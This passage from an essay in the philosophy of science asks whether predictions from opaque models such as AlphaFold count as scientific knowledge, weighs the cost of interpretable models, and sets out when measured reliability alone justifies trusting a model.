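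Zakharova gives up the third claim. She builds on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as an institution and no individual needs to have it in mind. A result counts as knowledge if it can be stated as a claim, if procedures make such claims likely to be true, and if other scientists or institutions can use it. A textbook that nobody is currently reading still contains knowledge. Bird's examples normally involve something that people could read, but Zakharova argues that even this is unnecessary. AlphaFold's hidden principle could then be part of scientific knowledge because science relies on it.

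This solution assumes that there is a hidden principle. Zakharova grants this for the sake of argument and leaves aside the possibility that AlphaFold uses shortcuts. If AlphaFold succeeds partly by matching a protein to its relatives, there may be no single principle of folding inside it. Bird's conditions also fit the predictions better than the principle, since a biologist can state a predicted shape and compare it with experimental results, but nobody can state or test a principle they can't read.

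It is also too early to call AlphaFold strongly opaque. Researchers have found and altered representations of charge and distance inside closely related networks. These findings are far from a complete account, but they suggest that people can partly understand how these networks work.

It may be simpler to weaken the second claim, so that an unconfirmed prediction can also be knowledge if well-tested methods produced it from enough data. Zakharova replies that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, and leaves its internal principle outside science. But a biologist who says she knows the enzyme's shape isn't claiming to know how AlphaFold works. The lottery comparison is also weaker than it looks, because every ticket has the same chance of winning, whereas AlphaFold gives each protein its own confidence score, and because experiments sometimes produce wrong structures too.

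Under the weaker claim, a confident prediction can be scientific knowledge for the natural enzyme but not for the altered one, because nobody has tested the method on enough proteins like the altered enzyme. Bird's conditions lead to the same conclusion, since they also require procedures that make a claim likely to be true.

### What do interpretable models cost?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, wants to avoid the problem by using models that people can follow from the start, especially for high-stakes decisions. As Kästner and Crook report, she objected in 2019 that methods for explaining a finished network "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". She also disputes the common belief that an interpretable model must be much less accurate. One of her reasons is that many models can be equally good (the Rashomon effect), and at least one of them may be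 simple.

The aftershock network is a good test of this claim. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its performance with a formula that had two fitted parameters and used how far the rock had slipped and the distance from the fault. Other examples also support Rudin. Replacing part of a network with Newton's formula improved its predictions of orbits, and simple linear methods have matched or beaten large single-cell models at predicting the effects of altering genes.

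Interpretable models have done much worse on other tasks. A rule based on the five named differences between male and female retinas would be far less accurate than the best network. On the Mac1 protein, AlphaFold 3 placed far more ligands correctly than a conventional program with physics-inspired formulas. No formula a person could follow predicts whole protein structures nearly as well as AlphaFold.

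In the cases that favour Rudin, researchers already had meaningful quantities to work with, such as distances and masses. With images and protein sequences, a model must first derive useful quantities from the raw data, and much of what a network learns is how to do that. These failures don't refute Rudin's claim, which is mainly about data whose variables already mean something, but they do mean that scientists cannot yet replace every opaque model. A sensible policy is to try a simple model first and measure how much accuracy, if any, the opaque one adds. For the altered enzyme, though, even a large difference in accuracy on natural proteins would not show which model to trust.

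### Which uses need a known strategy?

Scientists can trust a method on its measured reliability alone when new cases resemble the tested ones, or when someone will catch an error before it does much harm. Otherwise, they need new measurements or some knowledge of why the method works.

| Use | Is measured reliability enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which molecules to test first | Yes | Laboratory tests expose the false leads |
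| Forecasting tomorrow's weather | Yes, with continued checks | Forecasters see the errors within a day |
| Looking up a natural protein's shape | Usually, if confidence is high | Experiments have tested many similar proteins |
| Diagnosing patients at a new hospital | Only after tests there | The old score may depend on the old hospital |
| Predicting a change unlike any tested | No | There is no relevant record |
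| Explaining why something happens | No | A correct answer need not contain the reason |

In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that when mistakes are more serious, scientists need stronger evidence that a model fits the world and more insight into how it works. An error rate that is acceptable for choosing molecules to test could be too high for choosing a patient's treatment.

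Testing is also less adequate when someone may deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport weapons scanner that could be fooled by a written label, as CLIP was. Nobody could test every object with every label, but engineers who knew the scanner responded to written words could predict the problem and look for a solution.

Knowing a strategy does not guarantee that it will work outside the tested range. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it did not exist, and Einstein later explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Newton's law was fully readable and had an excellent record, yet it failed close to the Sun. Because physicists knew the assumptions behind the prediction, they could look for the missing planet, rule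 it out, and question the law. If AlphaFold is wrong about the altered enzyme, an experiment can reveal the error, but biologists don't yet know enough about AlphaFold's strategy to say which assumption failed.
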